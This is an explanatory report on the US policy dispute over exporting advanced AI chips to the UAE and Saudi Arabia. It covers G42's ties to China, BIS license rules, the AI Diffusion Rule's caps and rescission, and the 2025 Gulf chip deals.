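# The division among US policymakers over AI chip exports to the Gulf states

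## G42, Huawei and the first limits on chips for the Gulf, 2023–2024

In 2023 the US government began requiring a license for sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and their neighbors. American policymakers have disagreed ever since about how many chips these countries should get and on what conditions. One camp sees data centers in the Gulf as an extension of American technology, and expects the Gulf states to turn to China if the United States refuses them. The other fears that the chips, or the computing power they provide, will reach China, or that the Gulf monarchies will gain too much control over advanced AI. Many in the second camp are China hawks, policymakers of either party who put denying technology to China ahead of export sales.

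The dispute began over the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its dealings with the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. It later widened to include national caps on chip purchases, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025, and license-free sales to the UAE in 2026.

### Why the chips matter and how Washington controls them

Developers train an AI model by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers. This takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The finished model also needs chips to compute each answer. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and its leading products in 2023 were the A100 and the H100. A country without such chips can rent computing power abroad, but it cannot host a leading model at home.

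The Gulf governments want to host AI computing. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both made AI central to their development strategies, according to The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*. The UAE aims to use AI to diversify its economy and become a world technology hub, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls on chips, and so decides which chips Gulf buyers may purchase. An exporter of a controlled item may need an export license, which permits a particular sale abroad and can restrict who uses the goods and how.

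Whether a sale needs a license depends partly on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. Countries in Group D face restrictions under several headings, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Countries in Group A:5 receive favorable treatment. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024) lists all six Gulf monarchies in Group D. The UAE stayed there until July 2026, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved it to A:5.

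The buyer's identity also matters. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations, including Huawei. Exports to them need a license, which BIS often refuses. A listing can badly damage a company that depends on American suppliers. Huawei, for example, lost access to Google's Android system (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*).

### The October 2023 rule

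BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, with a rule aimed at China. In a filing dated August 28, 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a further license requirement on some A100 and H100 chips for certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East. The company did not name the countries or give a reason, according to Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries*.

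Two months later, on October 17, 2023, BIS announced a rule that made the requirement general. It replaced "China and Macau" with every destination in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 except those also in the favored groups A:5 or A:6, for a total of more than 40 countries. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that these included Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam but not Israel. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's most powerful data-center chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

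The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillion operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and data-center chips at or above that level now needed a license for the Gulf. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed one if its performance was high enough relative to its area. BIS added this density test because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Exporters could still send a weaker class of chips to the Gulf without a license or the advance notice that BIS required for China.

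China was the reason for these limits. BIS argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and speed up military decisions, and that China sought them to surpass American military power. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad that contained them. It hoped the wider rule would "further impair diversion channels through third countries", meaning the routes by which exported chips reach buyers or countries not authorized to have them.

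A license requirement addresses diversion fairly directly, because officials can examine the buyer before anything ships. It is less effective against remote access, in which a customer in Shenzhen, for example, uses chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet without ever possessing them. BIS knew of the problem and asked cloud companies to comment on rules that would require them to verify their customers' identities.

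The rule still allowed chip sales to the Gulf. BIS said it would generally presume approval for applications from countries outside Group D:5, whereas for China it presumed denial. The presumption of approval did not cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in the Gulf. Nvidia warned investors that it had no assurance of getting licenses promptly or at all. The rule mostly gave the administration leverage, because large Gulf orders for the best chips now needed a US license, and officials could ask for something in return.

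### The case against G42

In giving its reasons, BIS singled out third countries "with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), though it named no Gulf company. G42 fitted the description well. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. By late 2023 the company, then five years old, had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI and many business relationships in China (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*).

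The first public charges against G42 came from anonymous officials. On November 27, 2023, the New York Times reported that the Biden administration was pressing G42 to break with Huawei, which had supplied its technology infrastructure, and with other Chinese companies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had raised the matter with Tahnoon in person, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. Two officials familiar with intelligence reports said that G42's Chinese partnerships could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. The CIA had also written a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Its conclusions are not public, so the profile shows only that the agency was interested in him.

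G42 did not dispute the point about equipment. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the Times that the company was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware", and that it complied fully with regulations. At a conference two days later, Xiao said he had not "finished reading" the article. According to Gordon, he said G42 kept its American partners' data safe but conceded that G42's control ended once data or models reached a customer. He also confirmed that he had given up US citizenship for Emirati nationality.

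Corporate records provided firmer but narrower evidence. Within days of the Times article, The Wire China traced Xiao's earlier career at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. Pegasus opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015, with Xiao as executive director, and two years later agreed with Huawei to develop "smart city" and public safety technology. G42 itself had two Chinese subsidiaries, both run by a former chief operating officer of Yitu, an AI company under US sanctions over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42 had announced a joint Covid detection laboratory with the genetics company BGI in 2020, and in 2023 its investment fund took a $100 million stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The records establish these business ties but not that G42 passed on any American technology, and what the Beijing subsidiary did remains unclear. When asked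 about the findings, G42 spoke in general terms about its "responsible AI solutions".

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo dated January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with" a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024). He described DarkMatter as a corporate affiliate of G42 that made spyware, and noted that the State Department had fined its former American employees for breaking arms export law. He also alleged that G42 maintained "active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. BIS had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023, and Gallagher warned that G42 could give BGI the computing capacity to exploit genetic data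 on Americans.

The letter's sources are uneven. It bases its central claim about Xiao on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which it does not reproduce. The account of Pegasus in Beijing comes from The Wire China, and most of the footnotes cite press reports, including the Times article. The letter warns of diversion, the most important issue for chip exports, but identifies no American product that G42 had already diverted. It says that American hardware and software was "at significant risk for diversion", and that Huawei would undermine US controls if it gained access to advanced hardware through partners like G42.

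The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party was less careful in the summary of its *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) than in the letter itself. The summary states that a former UCLA scientist with links to G42 "stole" military-funded research, but the letter alleges that he did such research while enrolled in a Chinese talent program.

Gallagher asked the Commerce Department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List, and to explain by February 2 any decision to leave one off. G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government or military, and rejected the claim about Xiao's network. In a public statement that Cabral quotes, the company called its partnerships with some Chinese entities "standard practice among global technology companies", and said that its strategy since 2022 had been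 not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology. That strategy is hard to reconcile with its 2023 stake in ByteDance, unless G42 did not count an investment in a social media company as advanced technology.

A far more serious charge surfaced in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei. According to the intelligence, China had used the technology to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The newspaper cited six people familiar with the intelligence. Two said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Week's *UAE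 allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) reports that G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent".

No document supporting this account is public. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wanted the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE because of the report, but its *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) calls the report "unconfirmed". Some retellings make stronger claims. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes what G42 handed over as "U.S. technology", a detail absent from the other accounts. If the intelligence was right, G42 had already done with software what the hawks feared it would do with chips. That would also help explain why officials took such an interest in the company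 before the allegation was public.

### A bargain instead of a ban

The 2022 intelligence set off a fierce debate inside the Biden administration over whether to work more closely with the UAE on condition that it stop working with China. The White House sent senior officials to tell Tahnoon that his country had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. Raimondo reportedly warned the Emiratis, "one strike and you're out", according to The Week.

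The CIA also sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with American technology, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. He examined Xiao, the company's partnerships and its security practices, and relayed to the Emiratis what Washington wanted changed. The operation helped ease suspicion of G42, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of that report. The officer was judging whether the company would be safe to deal with after it had changed, so this account is consistent with the missile story.

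In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware in favor of American. "We cannot work with both sides," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2023). By April 2024 G42 was selling its stakes in Chinese companies in exchange for assured access to Nvidia chips and other US technology, Bloomberg reported. That month Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The deal gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board and included a binding security framework that the parties developed in consultation with both governments. According to FDD, the administration had held the investment back until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei equipment from its networks.

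An Entity List designation would have cut G42 off from American suppliers unless BIS licensed each sale, and supporters of the deal thought that would push Abu Dhabi toward Beijing. The deal instead replaced Huawei with an American company. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended it on those grounds in June 2024, saying that working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was "generally a positive development". The argument is strong on equipment, because inspectors can check whether a rack of Huawei servers has gone, but ownership and personal connections are harder to verify.

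G42's sale of its Chinese holdings did not end doubts about its ties to China. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats cite this as a sign that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing. Their document is partisan, and the transfer did take the fund off G42's books, but the money stayed in Abu Dhabi. In November 2024 INSS (2024), an Israeli security institute, found continuing doubt in Washington that G42 could fully break with Chinese companies, and listed BGI, Sinopharm and Tencent among its remaining connections.

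House Republicans were not persuaded either. In July 2024, three months after Microsoft announced its investment in G42, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Michael McCaul of Texas asked the administration for a classified briefing on what the intelligence agencies had learned about the company. McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Moolenaar had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the select committee in April.

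## The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission, January–May 2025

The Biden administration spent months brokering the deal with G42, which covered only that company. It also tried and failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE government, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration instead issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to the middle tier, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the caps never blocked a sale.

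### How the rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. Companies in 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries formed the middle tier.

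BIS chose the favored countries for their safeguards against diversion and for the likelihood that their companies would use AI to advance interests shared with the United States. No Gulf state was included. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) explains that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had become important investors in AI but remained outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements. The exception depended on where the parent company was headquartered as well as where the data center was located, so G42 could not have used it for a data center in France.

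The rule exempted small orders in the middle tier from licensing, so a buyer could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP each year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. It is unclear whether Gulf buyers could have used this exemption. Its own terms excluded only Macau and the embargoed countries, but the full text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also has a general list of exemptions available for Group D:4 countries, such as the UAE, and that list does not include this one.

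Larger orders needed a license, and BIS counted them against a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country reached the cap and deny applications after that. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

Data center operators could avoid the national cap by becoming "validated end users". A company from the middle tier could apply for this status one country at a time, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) names G42 as a possible applicant. Each such company's limit would rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, more than six times the cap for a whole country. BIS meant these limits to keep each operator about a year behind the largest training clusters.

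Companies from the United States and other favored countries could obtain a single approval covering most of the world. They could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau confirmed that chips for approved operators did not count toward the national cap. The UAE could therefore have hosted far more computing power than its cap alone allowed, with Microsoft and G42 building under separate allowances.

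The conditions for approval resembled what Washington had already demanded of G42. Operators could have no ties to the Chinese military and had to show that they no longer depended on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. Those from the middle tier also had to report their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

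The last part of the rule covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a license to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times Harithas's estimate for GPT-4. By default, it would deny licenses for recipients based outside the favored countries. Microsoft could have stored such weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi under strict security, but G42 could not have received a copy without a license. Emirati customers could still have used the models over the internet.

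### What the cap meant in chips

The October 2023 rule defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Chip makers usually count each step as two operations, so their advertised speeds already include the factor of 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Advertised speeds often assume "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the figure by skipping zeros, but the rule excludes this speedup.

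Exxact's *Comparing NVIDIA Tensor Core GPUs* lists the H100 at about 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without it, the more exact figure is 989.5 trillion:

- 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP per H100
- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also puts the cap at roughly 50,000 chips. By then Nvidia was moving to its faster Blackwell generation. Nvidia lists a system of eight Blackwell B200 chips at 72,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, or 9,000 trillion per chip:

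- 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 TPP per B200
- 790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 B200s

The same conversion gives the rule's other limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap with full increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Approved middle-tier operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
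| Approved middle-tier operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 |

Harithas argues that the caps would shrink as chips improved. They would allow fewer chips but no less computing power, so a country at its cap would lose ground only relative to countries that kept building.

The cap of 50,000 H100s still allowed a lot of computing power in early 2025. Harithas estimates the chips' cost at $1.25 billion and compares them with the roughly 25,000 older A100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the cap allowed around six times the computing power of GPT-4's training cluster. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, the chips could perform 10^25 operations in about six days and 10^26 in about two months.

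A Gulf government that put its whole allocation into one data center could have trained a model at the threshold BIS had set for the most advanced systems. BIS said the cap would allow only models "short of the frontier", but that was true only if buyers divided the chips among many projects or the frontier advanced quickly. The rule separately barred approved operators from training models above the threshold in middle-tier countries without permission.

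### The case for caps

BIS argued that advanced models could help people without expertise build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Every export of chips or model weights added some risk of theft or diversion. BIS also accepted that American companies would need large data centers abroad to stay ahead. It therefore sought to keep the biggest clusters in low-risk countries and let most other trade continue. This would also give officials time to study each generation of models before it spread.

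Case-by-case licensing already let officials reject a suspicious buyer. A cap also limits the total number of chips, which matters if a Gulf state could accumulate enough to rival American developers through purchases that each look harmless. Harithas adds that a cap would leave fewer surplus chips in circulation that could be diverted to China.

The caps also gave Washington something to bargain with. Governments could get more chips by offering security assurances, and companies could get approval by meeting American standards.

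### Industry and the middle tier object

Nvidia was the most prominent critic, according to Kharon. The National (2025) reported that the company attacked the Biden administration for acting "in its last days in office". In a blog post on January 13, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The complaint about gaming PCs was weak, because the rule let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centers to most of the world without a license. The competitive threat was more serious. Harithas judged Huawei to be at least one or two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap in the short term, but expected countries that resented the caps to gradually move away from American suppliers.

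Microsoft objected mainly to the numerical limits. In February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop them and keep the security standards, warning that middle-tier countries would otherwise turn to China. Defenders could argue that the limits on American cloud companies roughly matched existing practice, since industry data cited by Harithas show that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that it and the other favored countries together had more than three quarters. But industry-wide figures don't show how the limits would affect a company with plans for one country, and Microsoft had already invested in G42. The Carnegie Endowment, which favored keeping a tiered system, agreed that the 7 percent limit did little for security and proposed removing it.

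Oracle wanted to "flood the zone" with American products by exporting with few restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment replied that smuggling through third countries would continue, and that Washington would lose its leverage while a strategic industry moved to places, including the Gulf, with generous subsidies and different interests.

Governments in the middle tier resented their status. India and Israel complained, and Harithas described Poland and the Baltic states as bitter at their treatment despite their support for American security policy. BIS could answer that 50,000 chips would cover much of what most countries needed. Harithas thought that missed the point, since telling a country it is unlikely to win is different from forbidding it to try. The rule also set out no process for moving into the favored tier. The Carnegie Endowment proposed adding Israel, Poland and several others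 to that tier and giving India a higher cap.

For the Gulf states, it instead recommended that Washington "drive a hard bargain", requiring them to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors in exchange for chips. The Washington security institute CNAS (2025) recommended easy access to small quantities of chips for most countries, but "cap-like restrictions" on the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they could leapfrog the United States in AI. Many complaints about the rule therefore concerned its treatment of other countries, and a government could accept those complaints and still limit chip sales to the Gulf.

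Some China hawks in Congress opposed the caps. In April 2025 seven Republican senators, including the China hawk Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They argued, as Microsoft had, that it would push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed it. Some of the rule's clearest support came from outside Congress. The AI developer Anthropic endorsed it in April and asked for a lower limit on license-free orders, because smugglers could split a large purchase among several companies. The Carnegie Endowment shared that concern and suggested a limit of about 300 H100s per company instead of 1,700.

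### The rescission

BIS justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Industry had raised largely the same objections. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at some later date, a replacement.

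BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, all directed at China. One warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, and Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed or made these chips with American technology in violation of export controls. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that US law forbids anyone to deal knowingly in such goods, so a company could face penalties for using them anywhere in the world.

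BIS first stated in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere violated US export controls, but it soon revised the release to warn only of "risks". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the revision on May 16. Critics of the caps had predicted that Gulf companies would turn to Huawei, and even the milder warning made that harder.

Another document dealt with remote access. According to Steptoe, exporters might need a license if they knew that a data center would train models for a Chinese company and that those models could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign data center operator that trained such models could be added to the Entity List even if it had broken no rule. The remaining document listed warning signs of diversion and checks that sellers should make on new customers.

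The promised replacement was slow to appear. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited companies to submit proposals between April and June 2026. The program does not replace the caps with other controls. The formal repeal also seems to have stalled. In May 2025 BIS had only announced that it would rescind the rule, although Crowell & Moring wrote that month that BIS had "formally rescinded" it. CustomsMobile, which republishes US trade regulations, still showed the instructions for applying under a national TPP allocation when it checked the text on August 26, 2026.

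Exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia after the rescission, although some law-firm notes said otherwise. The October 2023 rule already required those licenses, and Steptoe points out that the rescission did not affect the earlier controls. With the Diffusion Rule gone, most buyers in Poland or India would need no license. For the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the rescission removed the fixed limit on the number of chips that BIS could approve. The administration could then negotiate the quantities itself, and it announced large chip deals with both countries the same week.

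## The Gulf chip deals and the argument over them, May 2025–June 2026

In mid-May 2025, President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced deals that could bring the Gulf well over a million advanced chips. The deals divided his officials and alarmed Democrats in Congress. They also moved slowly. By June 2026, Emirati officials had announced only a first delivery for the main Abu Dhabi project, without saying how many chips it contained. Iran had also attacked data centers in the region by then.

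### Terms, announcements and press reports

The US and UAE governments published few terms. They agreed on a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" in the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. It included a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The governments also promised to ease Emirati investment in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The framework doesn't give a number of chips. A second Commerce release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), adds that G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, and that only approved cloud providers and "US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) could use its computing power.

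Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites press reports that the UAE could import the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies on the campus. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* calls the chip agreement preliminary. If the chips were B200s, one year's imports would be about 23 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a single country.

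A week after the framework, G42 and its partners launched Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. G42 is building it for OpenAI with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Gulf Today (2025) reported that the first phase was due in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The Saudi deals were mostly company announcements. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 chips to Humain, the kingdom's new state-backed AI company. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone". The Axios article *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* reports that the Commerce Department still had to approve such deals.

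David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, helped lead the negotiations. While Trump was still in the region, Bloomberg reported (via NDTV) that several senior administration officials were looking for ways to slow the deals. The accords included general language barring Chinese firms from using the chips, but these officials wanted legally binding provisions before any announcement.

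Some of them also distrusted Sacks as a negotiator. He had been open to an Emirati request for a factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. He had also suggested at least evaluating a Saudi idea to install American chips in buildings that contained Huawei hardware. Some colleagues thought he only wanted a technical review, while others thought he was disregarding the danger. The accords included neither proposal.

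### Counting the server racks

Sacks thought diversion was easy to prevent. In Riyadh he said Washington only had to "send someone to a data center and count the server racks". He wrote on X that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", and that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would deal with the concern, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons.

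John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wanted "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went forward, as The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025) reports. On May 15, members of his committee introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location.

A criminal case brought in March 2026 has weakened Sacks and Huang's argument that AI servers are too bulky to smuggle. The Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others for allegedly diverting American AI chips to China, and prosecutors described "massive quantities of servers". Moolenaar put the case at $2.5 billion in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026). The charges remain allegations, and they don't show that chips leaked from the Gulf.

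A huge data center with a known owner is also easier to watch than a chain of resellers. Janet Egan of the security institute CNAS told The Cipher Brief that inspections and location tracking could manage smuggling "pretty well". Inspectors would have to look inside the racks, not just count them, to find a missing chip. Sacks was probably right that Washington could control diversion from a few large sites, as long as it sent inspectors regularly and gave them access to the hardware.

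### Chinese customers in the cloud

Counting racks would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi. Egan considered remote access the more worrying route, because a customer can hide behind a shell company. TSMC had already made AI chips for Huawei after failing to identify it behind a shell company. She said that even American cloud companies had no legal duty to investigate in depth who was using their chips, and that Washington would find such checks harder to enforce abroad.

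Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered that advanced data centers in the UAE would be under American management. He wrote that Washington would authorize them only if they worked with operators and cloud companies it had approved, such as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. Georgia Adamson of CSIS, another Washington research institute, put the American companies' share of the UAE's new computing capacity at about 80 percent. She had visited an Emirati data center and found its security robust in many ways, but questioned whether the Commerce Department had the staff and resources to monitor such sites.

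In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House hearing that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that could give American officials "total transparency" about improper access to its clusters. He called the system "unprecedented", according to MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), though G42 was still building it.

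Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that the limits on Chinese remote access came from conditions in the export licenses. The government kept those conditions secret, so outsiders could not judge how strict they were. Critics had no public case of a Chinese company training a model on chips covered by the new deals, and few of those chips had arrived.

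### Whether Huawei could have filled the orders

Sacks's larger argument was that a refusal would help China. He wrote in a post quoted by DW that every country would want to take part in AI, and "if we reject them, we will drive them into China's arms." Seven Democrats called the claim that China would fill the gap "false" in a joint statement on May 16, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025). They argued that China made fewer and worse chips than the deals offered. The statement carried weight because its signers included Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the senior Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee and the select committee.

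Huawei's sales efforts support the Democrats' argument. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was offering customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). It was keeping the better 910C for Chinese buyers, but offered foreign customers remote access to a 910C system in China. It had closed no deals. Emirati institutions had shown no interest, while the Saudi government's data and AI authority seemed more open.

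A senior Trump administration official estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, against Chinese demand of more than a million. Just Security cites a higher projection of 400,000, which is still less than the UAE's reported annual quota. American officials and Huawei itself say its Ascend chips are at least a generation behind Nvidia's.

These figures leave out a stockpile of 2.9 million 910B dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, which Huawei had obtained from TSMC. The stockpile allowed Huawei to make far more chips than it could with Chinese-made dies alone, at least for a while. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar argued in December that once Huawei had to rely on domestic production, it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C in quantity "or even at all".

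Officials disagreed about what these offers meant. Supporters of the deals wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could sign up customers and expand later. Skeptics thought Washington had time to insist on stronger terms because Huawei had only a few thousand old chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, warned Congress in June 2025 not to take "too much comfort" in China's low output. The skeptics' argument was stronger for 2025, because Huawei could not have supplied anything close to the announced quantities, but Sacks's case for moving quickly was stronger for later years, when Huawei might have more to sell.

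### An American outpost or a rival center

Supporters expected the sales to tie the Gulf to the United States. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote that they would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", meaning that Gulf customers would build on American chips, cloud services and models. If American companies ran four-fifths of the computing power, it would largely serve American businesses even though the data centers were in the Gulf.

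Critics worried about who would own the chips and where they would be. An unnamed US official conceded that by 2029 the world's most powerful AI training site might be Emirati. Bloomberg calculated that the United States would still hold the vast majority of the world's computing power even if every deal went through. But a country doesn't need most of the world's chips to train a leading model. Elon Musk's Colossus cluster in Tennessee, the world's largest in mid-2025, had 200,000 high-end chips. G42's reported share would reach that number in two years, with newer chips.

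Moolenaar supported the UAE deal on conditions meant to prevent this. In a letter to Lutnick dated June 27, 2025, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he praised the agreement's potential but warned against letting partners become "independent centers of frontier AI development". He proposed that:

- American cloud companies keep at least 51 percent of their advanced computing power at home;
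- no country without a defense treaty with the United States host more than 10 percent of the world's computing power for training frontier models;
- developers train all frontier models in the United States and keep the weights under American control;
- Emirati sovereign funds and private investors stay out of Chinese AI and semiconductors.

He also wanted agreements to limit total computing power instead of the number of chips, since each generation of chips is faster. The chairman, a Republican, was asking for limits much like those in the Diffusion Rule, which the Republican administration had abandoned six weeks earlier.

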